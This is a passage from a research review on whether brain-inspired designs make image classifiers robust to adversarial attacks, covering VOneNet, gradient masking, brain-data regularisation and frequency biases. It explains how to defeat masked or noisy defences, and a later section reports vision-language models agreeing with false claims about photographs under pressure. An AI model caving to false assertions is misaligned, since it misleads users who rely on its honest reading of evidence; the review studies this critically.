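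All 21 networks were robust, so the experiment cannot show whether adversarial training brings a network closer to people than standard training does. Earlier comparisons of robust and standard networks suggest that it does. The new experiment shows that adversarial training is not enough to make a network categorise as people do.

### What the training leaves unconstrained

These findings are compatible because adversarial training constrains a network's behaviour only near its training photographs. It lowers the worst loss within a distance ε of each photograph and sets no target for images further away. Since ε is a small fraction of the distance between two ordinary photographs, the boundary between lions and race cars can lie almost anywhere between photographs of the two.

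Much of the evidence in favour of robust networks comes from small changes to natural photographs, as in the experiments on controlling neurons and changing what people see. The benefit can extend to perturbations larger than those used in training, which still changed people's answers in predictable ways. But Reznik and colleagues point out that training does not guarantee this, and their generated images did not have to stay close to any photograph. Decision variable correlation also tests more than small changes, because it compares responses across many different pictures of an object. A network can therefore become more stable to small changes in each picture without ordering the pictures as a monkey's neurons do.

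The training objective can be wrong even for images close to the original. Golan and colleagues describe experiments in which a person changes a digit into a different one while staying within the distance allowed for perturbations. A network that has learned to keep its answer constant within that distance will still identify the changed digit as the original one.

Both groups suggest training networks to model what images of each category look like as well as label them, because this would also constrain the networks' behaviour far from the training photographs. The models that best predicted people's judgments of digits and CIFAR-10 images worked this way. No one has tested whether the approach would bring category boundaries closer to people's on ImageNet.

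## Does a simulated primary visual cortex make a network robust?

Adversarial training makes a network's early layers fit V1 better. Several groups have tested the reverse by building parts of the early visual system into a network and then attacking it. The best-known, VOneNet, classified about half of the attacked images correctly without any adversarial training, compared with about a sixth for a standard network. But the attacks were weak, and most of the gain depended on random noise inside the network. Noise can make an attack fail without making the network stable, and an earlier defence based on neurons had already shown that failed attacks can be misleading.

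### A defence that hid its gradients

Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that adversarial perturbations work because units add up many small inputs. Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, argued that real neurons avoid this. A neuron receives most of its input on branching fibres called dendrites, and stretches of dendrite can behave like switches. This limits how many inputs are simply added together, to somewhere between about ten and a few hundred at most. A switch that is firmly on or off also hardly reacts to a small change in its input.

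Nayebi and Ganguli did not simulate dendrites. They added a penalty during training that pushed every unit towards the flat parts of its response curve. For example, some of their networks used the sigmoid curve,

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

which rises from 0 to 1 and is steep only when the input z is near zero. The penalty on each unit was the slope of the curve at its current input, σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), so training favoured inputs far from zero.

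The test used three network designs and handwritten digits altered by Goodfellow's one-step attack with ε = 0.25. The networks with the penalty classified 94% to 98% of the attacked digits correctly. Adversarially trained networks of the same designs classified 82% to 91% correctly, and ordinary ones at most 6%.

Within weeks, Brendel and Bethge offered another explanation in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"* (2017). They trained their own sigmoid network with the penalty, and it too classified 96.6% of the attacked digits correctly. But more than 98% of the numbers in its gradients were exactly zero. For 97.9% of the images, the whole gradient was zero, so the attack had not changed the image.

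The zeros came from rounding. When a sigmoid unit's input is 20, its true slope is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, but a computer working with about seven significant digits rounds the output to exactly 1 and the slope to exactly 0. If the input is divided by four, the output is still 0.993, but the slope is about 0.002, which does not round to 0. Brendel and Bethge divided the inputs this way to compute a usable gradient, then tested the resulting images on the original network, whose accuracy fell to 1.7%.

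Brendel and Bethge did not have the original code, so they could not be certain that Nayebi and Ganguli's networks had the same weakness. Nayebi and Ganguli had also reported that their networks resisted attacks with many steps, but those attacks need gradients too, so rounding could have defeated them in the same way.

### How researchers check for gradient masking

Brendel and Bethge's network was an example of gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence can cause it. The gradient may be missing or wrong, for example because of rounding. It may shrink to almost zero or become extremely large in a very deep computation. Or it may vary randomly between runs of the network because the defence adds noise.

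A study of nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference in 2018 found that seven relied on gradient masking. Attacks tailored to each defence defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues did not rely on masking, and its network kept 47% accuracy under attack.

Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs:

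- A one-step attack works better than one with many steps.
- An attack that uses no gradients works better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no size limit still fails on some images.
- Random search finds perturbations that a gradient-based attack misses.
- Raising the size limit does not make the attack more successful.

The recommended way to attack a noisy network is to run it many times on the same image and average the gradients. The average of ten gradients has about a third (1/√10) as much random variation as a single gradient, so it is a much better estimate of how to change the image to make the network fail.

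A defence can obfuscate gradients without showing any of the five warning signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, studied one such defence, which adds noise to a network's weights. They combined it with adversarial training in a ResNet-50 that classified 100 ImageNet categories. With perturbations of L∞ size 4/255, the noise appeared to raise accuracy under attack from 50.9% to 60.6%. When they averaged 25 gradients at each step of the attack, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.5%, worse than without the noise.

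A standard set of attacks also helps, because it keeps researchers from choosing attacks that happen to suit their defence. AutoAttack, which the RobustBench leaderboard uses, contains three white-box attacks and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Redgrave and Czajka point out that masked gradients cannot stop Square Attack. But AutoAttack was meant for networks without noise. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) explains that AutoAttack's attacks usually stop as soon as the network makes one mistake. A noisy network may make that mistake by chance and classify the same image correctly the next time.

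### How VOneNet works

VOneNet came from DiCarlo's laboratory. Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, first compared 30 networks trained on ImageNet. They measured how well each network predicted the responses of 102 macaque V1 neurons and how accurate it was under weak white-box attacks. The two measures correlated at r = 0.85. The three adversarially trained networks scored highly on both, but the correlation was still 0.73 without them.

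This could mean that processing images as V1 does makes a network robust. It could also mean that some third property, such as ignoring very fine detail, improves both scores. To test the first possibility, the researchers replaced the first block of a standard network with a simulation of V1. Images pass through it in four steps:

1. **Filters.** The simulation has 512 Gabor filters, the striped patches that resemble V1 simple cells. Their angles, stripe widths and sizes are random draws from published measurements of V1 neurons, and training never changes them. Each filter looks at only one of the three colour channels.
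2. **Simple and complex cells.** Half of the filters act as simple cells, with negative outputs set to zero. The other half act as complex cells. Each complex cell combines the outputs a and b of two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart, using a formula proportional to √(a² + b²). If a striped pattern slides across the cell's receptive field, a falls as b rises, and the response stays nearly constant.
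3. **Noise.** Across repeated presentations of an image, the variance of a V1 neuron's spike count is roughly equal to its mean. The simulation therefore adds a random number to each unit's activity, with a variance equal to that activity.
4. **A trained network.** A small trainable layer compresses the 512 feature maps to the number that the rest of the original network expects. Training on ImageNet then proceeds as usual, with the noise switched on.

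The noise is typically larger than the average response. The researchers scaled the activity to match the average response of V1 neurons, which is 0.324 spikes in 25 milliseconds. At that level, the standard deviation of the noise is √0.324 ≈ 0.57 spikes. The network can still recognise objects because the simulation has about 1.6 million units (512 filters at 56 × 56 positions) with independent noise, and later layers can combine their responses.

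The simulated V1 scored 0.375 at predicting the recorded V1 neurons, higher than any standard network in the comparison and about the same as the adversarially trained networks.

### Results under weak and strong attacks

Dapello and colleagues built VOneNets from three networks, and all three became more robust. They studied the ResNet-50 version most closely. They attacked it with 64 steps of projected gradient descent, averaging ten gradients at each step. They also tested it on common corruptions, which are degradations such as noise, blur, fog and heavy compression that nobody has computed against a network. The accuracies were:

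| ResNet-50 version | White-box attacks | Common corruptions | Normal images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 16.4% | 38.8% | 75.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ size 4/255 | 52.3% | 32.3% | 62.4% |
| VOneNet | 51.1% | 40.0% | 71.7% |

VOneNet nearly matched adversarial training against these attacks and lost much less accuracy on normal images. It also avoided the extra computation needed to generate attacks during training.

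However, the comparison does not show that VOneNet is as robust as an adversarially trained network in general, because the white-box column averages six weak attacks. The two that used the L∞ norm had sizes of 1/1020 and 1/255. The first is a quarter of one brightness step, too small for an ordinary image file to store. The usual test size on ImageNet, 4/255, is 16 times the first and 4 times the second. Weak attacks are still informative for a model of human vision, since people almost always miss changes of 1/255 and standard networks fail on them.

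Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025), in *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, later tested a slightly modified VOneNet with stronger attacks:

| L∞ size | Standard ResNet-50 | VOneNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/1020 | 23.4% | 62.6% |
| 1/255 | 0.4% | 30.4% |
| 4/255 | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| 16/255 | 0.2% | 0.0% |

VOneNet withstands perturbations roughly four times as large as a standard network does. But it fails almost completely at a perturbation size of 4/255, where the top network on RobustBench reaches 62% accuracy.

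The advantage at small perturbation sizes is probably not just gradient masking. Piper and colleagues raised the number of averaged gradients from 10 to 64, and VOneNet's accuracy at 1/255 fell only slightly. Using more than about 32 attack steps did not help the attack much either. Averaging gradients exposed the noisy defence in Popovic's experiment, so passing this check is better evidence against gradient masking than the absence of warning signs.

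Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, tested the simulated V1 independently on CIFAR-10, at the usual L∞ size of 8/255. They placed it in front of a small convolutional network and compared it with adversarial training. They also tried a different front end, the wavelet scattering transform, which comes from mathematics and has no settings based on neural recordings. It analyses an image with fixed filters at several scales and angles. To its output they added Gaussian noise of constant strength. These are some of their results:

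| CIFAR-10 network | Normal images | Projected gradient descent, 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarially trained | 58.1% | 31.5% |
| Simulated V1 with V1-style noise | 58.7% | 9.5% |
| Simulated V1 without noise | 64.4% | 0.9% |
| Wavelets with weak constant noise | 56.3% | 20.7% |
| Wavelets with stronger constant noise | 46.1% | 24.8% |
| Wavelets without noise | 76.4% | 0.04% |

At about the same accuracy on normal images, the wavelet network was twice as robust as the one with the simulated V1, and the adversarially trained network was three times as robust. The experiment may understate what the simulated V1 can do, because CIFAR-10 images are tiny and the network after it had only three convolutional layers. Still, the ImageNet results at 4/255 show a similar pattern.

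Su and Kempe also ran AutoAttack, which left the network with the simulated V1 at 27.6% accuracy and the adversarially trained one at 26.2%, seemingly reversing the ranking. AutoAttack should be at least as strong as ordinary projected gradient descent, and it was against the adversarially trained network. It was much weaker against the noisy network with the simulated V1, probably because it stops at the first mistake, so the lower figure of 9.5% is the better estimate for that network.

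### Which parts of the simulated V1 matter

Dapello and colleagues changed or removed one part of the simulated V1 at a time and retrained the network. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the full VOneNet:

| Change | White-box attacks | Common corruptions | Normal images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filter settings drawn evenly from the biological range | +0.4 | −1.1 | −0.5 |
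| No filters for fine stripes | −3.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |
| No filters for broad stripes | −1.6 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| No complex cells | −4.5 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| No simple cells | −2.0 | −4.8 | −2.1 |
| No noise | −30.6 | +1.5 | +2.6 |

Without noise, accuracy under attack was about 20.5% (51.1 − 30.6), only four points above the standard ResNet-50. The simulated V1 predicted the recorded neurons about equally well with and without noise, so a good fit to V1 is not enough to make a network robust, despite the correlation that motivated the design. That correlation may arise because training changes some property of ordinary networks, such as how strongly they respond to fine detail, that affects both their robustness and their fit to V1.

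Adding the same kind of noise after the first block of a standard ResNet-50 made it more robust, but the gain was less than half of VOneNet's, measured by the average of the attack and corruption scores. The V1 filters and the noise therefore work better together than either does alone. One possible reason is that a trainable first block can learn to amplify faint patterns until they stand out from the noise, while VOneNet's fixed filters cannot.

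The researchers then trained VOneNet with noise but switched the noise off during the attack and the test. More than half of the gain in robustness remained. Random gradients could not have weakened the attack in this version, which suggests that training with noise changes what the later layers learn. If a unit's activity varies a lot between presentations of the same image, later layers cannot rely on small differences in it, so an attack that produces only small differences has less effect.

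A follow-up, *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021), measured how far attacks spread out each category's activity patterns. The spread grew fastest in a standard network, more slowly in VOneNets and most slowly in an adversarially trained network.

Where the noise is added also seems to matter. Dapello and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained with altered textures and with noise added directly to the photographs. It handled common corruptions well, with 52.6% accuracy, but its accuracy under attack was only 17.3%, about the same as the standard network's.

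### Do the filters have to match measured V1 neurons?

In VOneNet, drawing the filter settings evenly from the biological range, rather than from the measured distributions, made no clear difference under attack (+0.4 points, standard deviation 0.8). Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023) concluded in *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* that the measured distributions are essential, but they tested only common corruptions, so the two results are compatible.

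Barbulescu and colleagues removed the noise from the simulated V1 and put it in front of a smaller network, ResNet-18, which they trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. With filters drawn from V1 measurements, accuracy on corrupted images was 7.85% higher, in relative terms, than the standard network's. With evenly drawn filters, accuracy was 8.72% lower than with the measured ones, which roughly cancels the gain. The measured distributions did better on all 15 types of corruption.

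In the version with evenly drawn settings, filters with very small receptive fields that detect very fine stripes had too much influence on the later layers. These filters respond strongly, but V1 has few neurons like them. Similar filters had similar weights in both versions, so the difference came mainly from the number of filters of each kind.

There is no comparable evidence that the exact distributions matter for robustness to attacks. Su and Kempe's wavelets, which use no measurements from monkeys, were more robust than the simulated V1. But wavelets, like V1 filters, respond to stripes at particular angles and scales. Their success suggests that a network can do without the measured settings, but V1-like filtering may still be useful.

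### Adding the retina and thalamus

VOneNet starts at V1 and leaves out the processing in the retina and thalamus. Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024), in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, added a simulation of these earlier stages. The simulation first adjusts each part of the image for the local brightness, then applies filters that compare the light at a point with the light around it. One group of simulated cells also scales its responses according to the local contrast.

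On Tiny ImageNet, this simulation alone raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on corrupted images by a relative 12% or so, and by about 18% when combined with the simulated V1. The networks contained no noise, and the researchers did not test them against adversarial attacks.

The 2025 study by the same group filled both gaps. Its network, EVNet, adds noise at the early stage as well as in V1, and the researchers tuned the early stage to match six measured properties of neurons in the thalamus. With perturbations of L∞ size 1/255, EVNet was 38.8% accurate and VOneNet 30.4%. EVNet's accuracy fell to 3.0% at 4/255, and it failed completely at 16/255. On normal images it was 70.4% accurate, five percentage points below the standard network.

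EVNet scored an average of 28.3% across twelve attacks of different sizes and norms, compared with 26.1% for VOneNet and 31.3% for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. These averages understate how much the networks differ under strong attacks, because half of the attacks were weak ones that VOneNet already handled well.

The group also removed parts of EVNet and measured its accuracy under the six weakest attacks. Without the simulated V1, accuracy fell only from 53.8% to 51.8%, so a noisy simulation of the retina and thalamus provides nearly all of the benefit by itself. Removing the early noise lowered accuracy more, by about five points, even though the researchers increased the noise in V1 to compensate. They did not test EVNet with all of its noise removed.

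Some of these changes also affected how closely the simulated V1 resembled real V1. The researchers measured this resemblance by comparing 22 properties, such as preferred angle and receptive field size, with published recordings. Two of the changes involved cell types in the early stage: P cells, which carry colour information, and M cells, which respond only to differences in brightness.

| EVNet version | Similarity to V1 (maximum 1) | Accuracy under weak attacks |
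| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 0.826 | 54% |
| Without P cells | 0.845 | 47% |
| Without M cells | 0.763 | 54% |
| Without scaling to contrast | 0.768 | 53% |
| Without adjustment for brightness | 0.826 | 55% |

Removing P cells made the network slightly more similar to V1 but less robust. Part of that loss was general, since accuracy on normal images also fell by ten points. Removing M cells or the scaling to contrast made the network less similar to V1 but barely changed its robustness. So when a front end based on biology improves robustness, the features that make it resemble V1 are often not responsible.

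*Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (April 2026) describes a front end with no trainable settings that simulates the electrical connections between neighbouring retinal cells. The researchers report that it helps to defend a network, but that the benefit disappears if gradients can pass through it during training. They attribute this to attacks that exploit the training gradient. If the front end also blocks the gradients that an attack needs, some of the benefit could be gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues introduced an attack for such cases that uses a smooth approximation of the blocking component to compute gradients, which could settle the question.

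## Does fitting networks to brain and behavioural data make them robust?

VOneNet and its successors build in known features of the visual system. Another approach keeps an ordinary architecture and trains the network to respond to images as recorded neurons do. Researchers hope the network will learn whatever keeps vision stable, even if nobody has identified it. Networks trained this way become somewhat harder to fool. But with mouse recordings, the gain was far smaller than that from adversarial training, and much of it did not depend on the recordings.

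### Adding brain data to the loss

Ordinary training lowers a classification loss. To bring in brain data, researchers add a second term that grows as the network's activity departs from the brain's:

L = L_task + α · L_similarity,

where α sets how much the second term counts. This is called neural regularisation, or co-training when the network learns to predict the neurons' responses as a second task.

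Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, compared pairs of images, as representational similarity analysis does. If rᵢ is the pattern of responses to image i, and r̄ is the average pattern over all images, the similarity of images i and j is

S_ij = (rᵢ − r̄) · (rⱼ − r̄) / ( ‖rᵢ − r̄‖ ‖rⱼ − r̄‖ ).

It is 1 when the two patterns depart from the average in the same direction and 0 when their departures are unrelated. The researchers computed it for the neurons and for the network, and penalised the difference:

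L_similarity = [ arctanh(S_ij of the network) − arctanh(S_ij of the neurons) ]².

The arctanh function stretches the scale near 1 and −1, so a gap between 0.9 and 0.8 adds about 14 times as much to the loss as one between 0.1 and 0. Training determined which of five layers to match, and this was usually an early one.

Co-training instead trains one layer together with weights that predict the neurons' responses from it, which raises neural predictivity directly. Li and colleagues consider this a looser constraint, because these weights can make up for large differences between the layer and the brain.

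### Mouse V1

Li and colleagues recorded about 8,000 neurons at a time in the visual cortex of awake mice viewing 5,100 grey photographs. Most photographs appeared only once, so the responses were very noisy. The researchers therefore trained a small convolutional network to predict the responses, and used its noise-free predictions, averaged over eight recordings, as the target.

They added the similarity term while training a ResNet-18 on grey CIFAR-10 images. Under the strongest random noise they tested, its accuracy rose from about 20% to about 50%. They then searched for the smallest perturbation that changed the network's answer on each of 1,000 test images, tuning the white-box attacks separately for every network. These are the median sizes:

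| Source of the target similarities | L∞ | L2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (ordinary training) | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| A layer of a trained VGG network | 0.0028 | 0.11 |
| Mouse V1, shuffled across images | 0.0030 | 0.11 |
| Mouse V1 | 0.0034 | 0.13 |

With the mouse data, an attack needed an L∞ perturbation 36% larger than without it. More than half of that gain also appeared with the shuffled data, which no longer contained information about which images the mouse brain treats as similar. The researchers report a median of 0.029 for an adversarially trained network, nearly 12 times the figure for ordinary training. On a brightness scale of 0 to 255, the median was 0.6 of a step with ordinary training, 0.9 with the mouse data and about 7 with adversarial training.

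Training directly on the recorded mouse brain responses did not give the same protection against random noise as training on a convolutional network's predictions of those responses. Some of the benefit may come from the smoothness of the predictions, though imitating a VGG layer, another smooth target, helped less.

### Replacing the neurons with pixels

Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, asked whether the method needs neural recordings. They found that the similarities between images predicted for mouse V1 correlated at r = 0.83 with the similarities between the images' pixel values. They therefore kept the loss of Li and colleagues but replaced the neural target with one based on pixel similarity. The target is 1 for pairs of images with a pixel similarity above 0.8, −1 for pairs below −0.8, and 0 for all other pairs.

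Under the rule, the network is trained to give unrelated responses to any two images unless they are nearly the same, or nearly the reverse of each other, pixel by pixel. Networks trained this way withstood random noise, transferred perturbations and an attack that uses only the network's predictions about as well as networks trained on the mouse data. Neither kind of training helped against SimBA, another attack that does not use gradients. A rule based on as few as 100 images gave a worthwhile gain in robustness.

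None of these attacks uses the target's weights, so the two methods may still differ under a white-box attack. For the attacks tested, the recordings did not improve robustness beyond what the pixel rule achieved. A pixel rule could plausibly replace recordings from V1, the cortical area closest to the image, but it is a much less obvious substitute for recordings from an area such as IT, where very different pictures of the same object can produce similar responses.

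### Monkey V1 and IT

The shuffled control gave a different result in monkeys. In *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021) used recordings from 458 V1 neurons in two awake macaques that viewed about 24,000 greyscale photographs. They too first trained a network to predict the neurons' responses, then used its output as the second task for a VGG-19 that was learning to classify Tiny ImageNet.

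Their main tests used 14 common corruptions rather than adversarial attacks. Co-training improved accuracy on nine of the 14, mostly noise, blur and digital distortion, but did not help with weather effects such as fog. Shuffling the responses across images removed the benefit. Among the networks co-trained on real responses, those that predicted V1 better were also more robust, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy on normal images.

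Safarani and colleagues also tested whether co-training can transfer robustness from one system to another. They trained the early layers of one network on corrupted images, then co-trained a second network on the first one's responses to clean images. The second network became nearly as robust to the corruptions as the first, although it was never trained on corrupted images. Since the method can transfer robustness from a robust source, the smaller gain from monkey V1 may reflect limited data, a network that predicted V1 responses poorly, or a V1 that is not especially robust.

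IT is a more natural source of training data if stability develops along the ventral stream. *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations* (Dapello, Kar and colleagues, 2023) reports that fitting a network to macaque IT made it more robust to adversarial attacks and brought its behaviour closer to people's. *Bridging Artificial and Primate Vision* (Djambazovska, 2023), a master's thesis, also reports greater robustness to attacks and other image changes after fitting a network's late layers to IT recordings. The fitted network also resembled IT more closely in animals whose recordings were not used in training, so it had learned more than the quirks of the monkeys it was trained on.

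### Successive areas of the human ventral stream

If the brain builds up stability in stages, matching networks to later areas should make them more robust than matching them to V1. A group at the University of Illinois tested this by training networks to classify ImageNet photographs while matching their second-to-last layer to human brain responses in one of seven areas. These areas ranged from V1 to the temporal-occipital region (TO), an advanced stage of the human ventral stream. In *Evaluating ventral visual stream contributions to human visual robustness*, Shao (2025) reports that the further up the stream the matched area was, the more robust the network became.

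*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) has more thorough controls than the mouse study: networks guided by random signals and, separately, by V1 and TO responses matched to the wrong images. The researchers trained every version five times from different starting weights and attacked it with projected gradient descent at several L∞ sizes. Networks guided by correctly matched responses consistently outperformed all the controls, so the gain depended on pairing each response with the right image. The score, the area under the curve of accuracy against perturbation size, ranks these networks but gives little indication of how they would compare with an adversarially trained one.

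A simple pixel rule would not predict the steady improvement from V1 to TO, but the full detail of the recordings may not be necessary. According to Shao and colleagues, earlier work found that giving networks only the coarse arrangement of human brain responses was enough to reproduce the benefit qualitatively. The later areas may therefore mainly provide information about which broad groups of images belong together, and people's similarity judgments might provide it too.

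### Low and middle spatial frequencies

Another possible explanation is that training on brain data makes a network rely less on fine detail. Attias and colleagues found that their networks relied more on low spatial frequencies (broad light and dark areas) than ordinary networks did, and others have reported the same for networks trained on neural data. However, people recognise objects using a one-octave band in the middle range, from 28 to 56 cycles per image, known as the "human channel". A blurred photograph often keeps part of this band, so when experiments seemed to show a benefit from low frequencies, the benefit may have come from the middle ones.

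Shao and colleagues first measured which frequencies their guided networks relied on. An attack with a limited budget should concentrate on the frequencies to which a network is most sensitive, so they computed perturbations of L∞ size 4/255 and measured how much of their energy fell in each band. Across the guided and control networks, the share in a band correlated with robustness as follows:

| Band (cycles per image) | Correlation with robustness |
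| --- | --- |
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 (the human channel) | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

A correlation of 0.98 makes the human channel look like the cause. To test this, the researchers trained new networks without brain data and pushed them to rely on chosen bands. Any image is a sum of striped patterns, and the positions of the stripes determine where edges and objects appear. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they scrambled these positions in every band except the chosen one, so only that band still carried usable information about the object.

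The networks came to rely more on the chosen bands, but those pushed towards the human channel became less robust than ordinary networks. The stronger push reduced robustness more. Pushing networks towards low frequencies improved robustness slightly or not at all, although it shifted their frequency use much further than brain guidance had. Combining the two bands also reduced robustness. In the reverse experiment, scrambling only the human channel did less damage than scrambling only the frequencies below 3.5.

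An earlier conference abstract from the project, *Low Spatial Frequency and the Human Channel Biases* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026), reports no improvement from any of these biases. It describes somewhat different ways of altering the images, so the small low-frequency gain in the full paper may depend on the method. Either way, frequency preference cannot explain most of the effect of guidance.

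The networks pushed towards particular frequency bands also showed little or no increase in similarity to human V1, V4 or TO. Shao and colleagues suggest that brain guidance makes a network's image categories more compact and easier to separate, and that the shift in frequencies is a side effect. The earlier result with the coarse arrangement supports this, but they leave open which changes to the arrangement matter most. They acknowledge that their training images pushed a whole network towards one band, whereas neurons within a single brain area prefer many frequencies.

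### Training on the image regions people use

People can also supply training data without having their brains scanned. *Adversarial Alignment* (Linsley, Feng and colleagues, 2023) used ClickMe, a collection of nearly 200,000 ImageNet photographs on which people had marked the parts that matter for recognising the object. These are usually the faces of animals and the wheels and fronts of cars.

Their method, the neural harmonizer, compares a person's map with the network's own map, which is the gradient of its output with respect to each pixel. In simplified form, the loss is

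L = L_task + λ · Σᵢ ‖ Pᵢ(network's map) − Pᵢ(person's map) ‖,

where Pᵢ blurs and shrinks a map to the ith of several scales. Comparing several scales lets the network match the general location of a region without copying every detail of the map.

The researchers attacked 283 networks, including 14 trained with the harmonizer and four adversarially trained ones, and measured the average L2 size of the smallest successful perturbation for each. This was 14.69 for a harmonized ResNet-50 and 23.95 for an adversarially trained one. The harmonized network therefore tolerated perturbations only about 60% as large, but it classified normal images 14% more accurately.

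Linsley and colleagues also measured where the perturbations fell. Attacks on harmonized networks overlapped most with the regions people had marked. For example, an attack on a picture of a monkey distorted only the face. Attacks on all other networks, including the adversarially trained ones, changed the background at least as much as the object. Linsley and colleagues argue that a perturbation concentrated on the face would be easier for people to notice and might mislead them too, but confirming this would take an experiment with people.

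The attack is expected to target the marked regions, because the harmonizer trains a network's gradients to match the human maps and a white-box attack follows those gradients. The increase in perturbation size is more informative, because training does not directly optimize for it.

Among the other networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tolerated larger perturbations (a rank correlation of 0.70), but those perturbations overlapped less with the human maps (−0.53). The result is surprisingly favourable to large standard networks. The most accurate one tolerated perturbations about as large as the adversarially trained networks did, whereas robust networks do far better than standard ones on RobustBench's tests.

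The attack may explain some of the discrepancy. It took only three gradient steps at each perturbation size it tried, so it may have missed small perturbations that a longer search would find, and missed more of them in some networks than in others. Image size also matters, because the most accurate network takes images of 336 by 336 pixels, and the same change to every pixel has an L2 norm 1.5 times as large there as at 224 by 224. The L∞ norm of such a change does not depend on image size, and the correlation with accuracy was about the same (0.72) when the researchers used that norm. A small test with a slower, stronger attack also gave a similar pattern.

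### Are existing networks that resemble the brain more robust?

These experiments change a network's training and measure the result. If resemblance to the brain generally brings robustness, the two should also go together across networks built for other purposes. In their survey of 118 networks, Hoak and colleagues compared three kinds of Brain-Score test under AutoAttack at L∞ sizes of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255. At best, average scores explained these shares of the variance in robust accuracy:

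| Type of test | Variance explained |
| --- | --- |
| Neural responses | 13% |
| Human-like behaviour | 7.1% |
| Engineering tasks, such as recognising distorted images | 27% |

The engineering tasks involve no brain or behavioural data, yet they predicted robustness best. The behavioural scores were reliably related to robustness only at the smallest perturbation size.

Some individual tests predicted robustness much better than the averages did. These included the texture tests for V1 and V2, and tests that show an object with the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Networks that classify such pictures by shape tended to be more robust. But Hoak and colleagues examined 106 tests at three perturbation sizes, which gives 318 correlations, and some of these would look strong by chance. The networks are also not independent, because many share an architecture or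 a training method. If adversarially trained networks tend to classify by shape, for example, the shape tests will predict robustness even if classifying by shape does nothing to protect a network.

The survey left out seven VOneNets because AutoAttack failed to run on them. Hoak and colleagues suggest that earlier work may have overestimated the robustness of these networks. But an attack that fails to run doesn't show whether a network is robust, and Piper later ran tests with averaged gradients and found a real but limited advantage.

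A correlation across existing networks is useful for choosing what to test next, but it cannot establish that making a network more brain-like will make it more robust. In the frequency experiments, a correlation of 0.98 suggested a change that turned out to do harm. The correlation between V1 fit and robustness that inspired VOneNet was similarly misleading, because the simulated V1 gave little protection without noise. Making a network more robust does not reliably make it more brain-like either. Qian and colleagues found that adversarial training made networks much less similar to standard ones without bringing them any closer to the monkeys.

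### Misleading claims about a picture

Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1–V3*, extended the question from altered images to misleading words. They tested 12 vision-language models with downloadable weights and between 256 million and 10 billion parameters. For each model, they measured how well its vision encoder predicted brain scans of eight people looking at photographs. They then showed the model a photograph with a false claim about it, for example that a clearly visible dog was not there, and asked whether it agreed. If it disagreed, they pressed the claim in a second message. Each model received 6,400 such prompts.

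Models whose encoders better predicted activity in the early visual areas gave in to false claims less often (r = −0.441). There was almost no such relation for areas that respond mainly to faces, bodies or words. Shah and colleagues propose that an encoder that accurately represents basic features such as edges gives the model stronger visual evidence against a false claim. They cite as support that the correlation was strongest for claims that an object was absent (r = −0.597).

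With only 12 models, the evidence is weak. When the models' scores were shuffled at random, a correlation at least this negative appeared 7.1% of the time, above the usual 5% threshold. The 95% bootstrap interval, from −0.740 to −0.031, only just excludes zero. Of 30 combinations of brain region and type of claim, only the result for absent objects (p = 0.040) met the threshold, and it was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. The correlation stayed negative whichever model the researchers left out, but these 12 checks use mostly the same data, so they are not independent.

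The measure of resistance is also doubtful. Every claim was false, so a model that always disagreed would get a perfect score without using the image. Three models agreed with exactly 80.7% of the first messages, and two of them had identical final rates of 96.5%, which suggests that their answers depended more on the wording than on the image. Qwen2-VL-2B, which had the best fit to the early visual areas, agreed with the false claims 73.1% of the time, compared with 8.5% for its successor, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which had a slightly worse fit. Differences in how developers train the language part of a model could easily produce a gap of that size. Shah and colleagues propose fine-tuning a vision encoder to fit human V1 to V3 better and then repeating the prompts, which would test the link directly if the language part stayed the same.

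## Do noise, feedback and lifelike visual experience make networks robust?

Standard networks lack the random variation in neurons' responses, the feedback from higher visual areas to lower ones, the uneven sharpness of the eye and the blurred sight of the first months of life. Researchers have added each of these to networks to try to make them robust. Random noise inside the network has the best evidence, though it protects only against very small perturbations. Feedback has brought modest gains. Blurred or developing vision helps most clearly with visible damage to an image, which is a different problem from computed perturbations.

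When a unit sums many pixels, random changes to those pixels mostly cancel out, while changes computed to fool the network add up. A network that relies on coarse averages can therefore cope well with grainy photographs and still be easy to attack. Papers often use "robustness" for both resistance to noise and resistance to attack.

### Random responses

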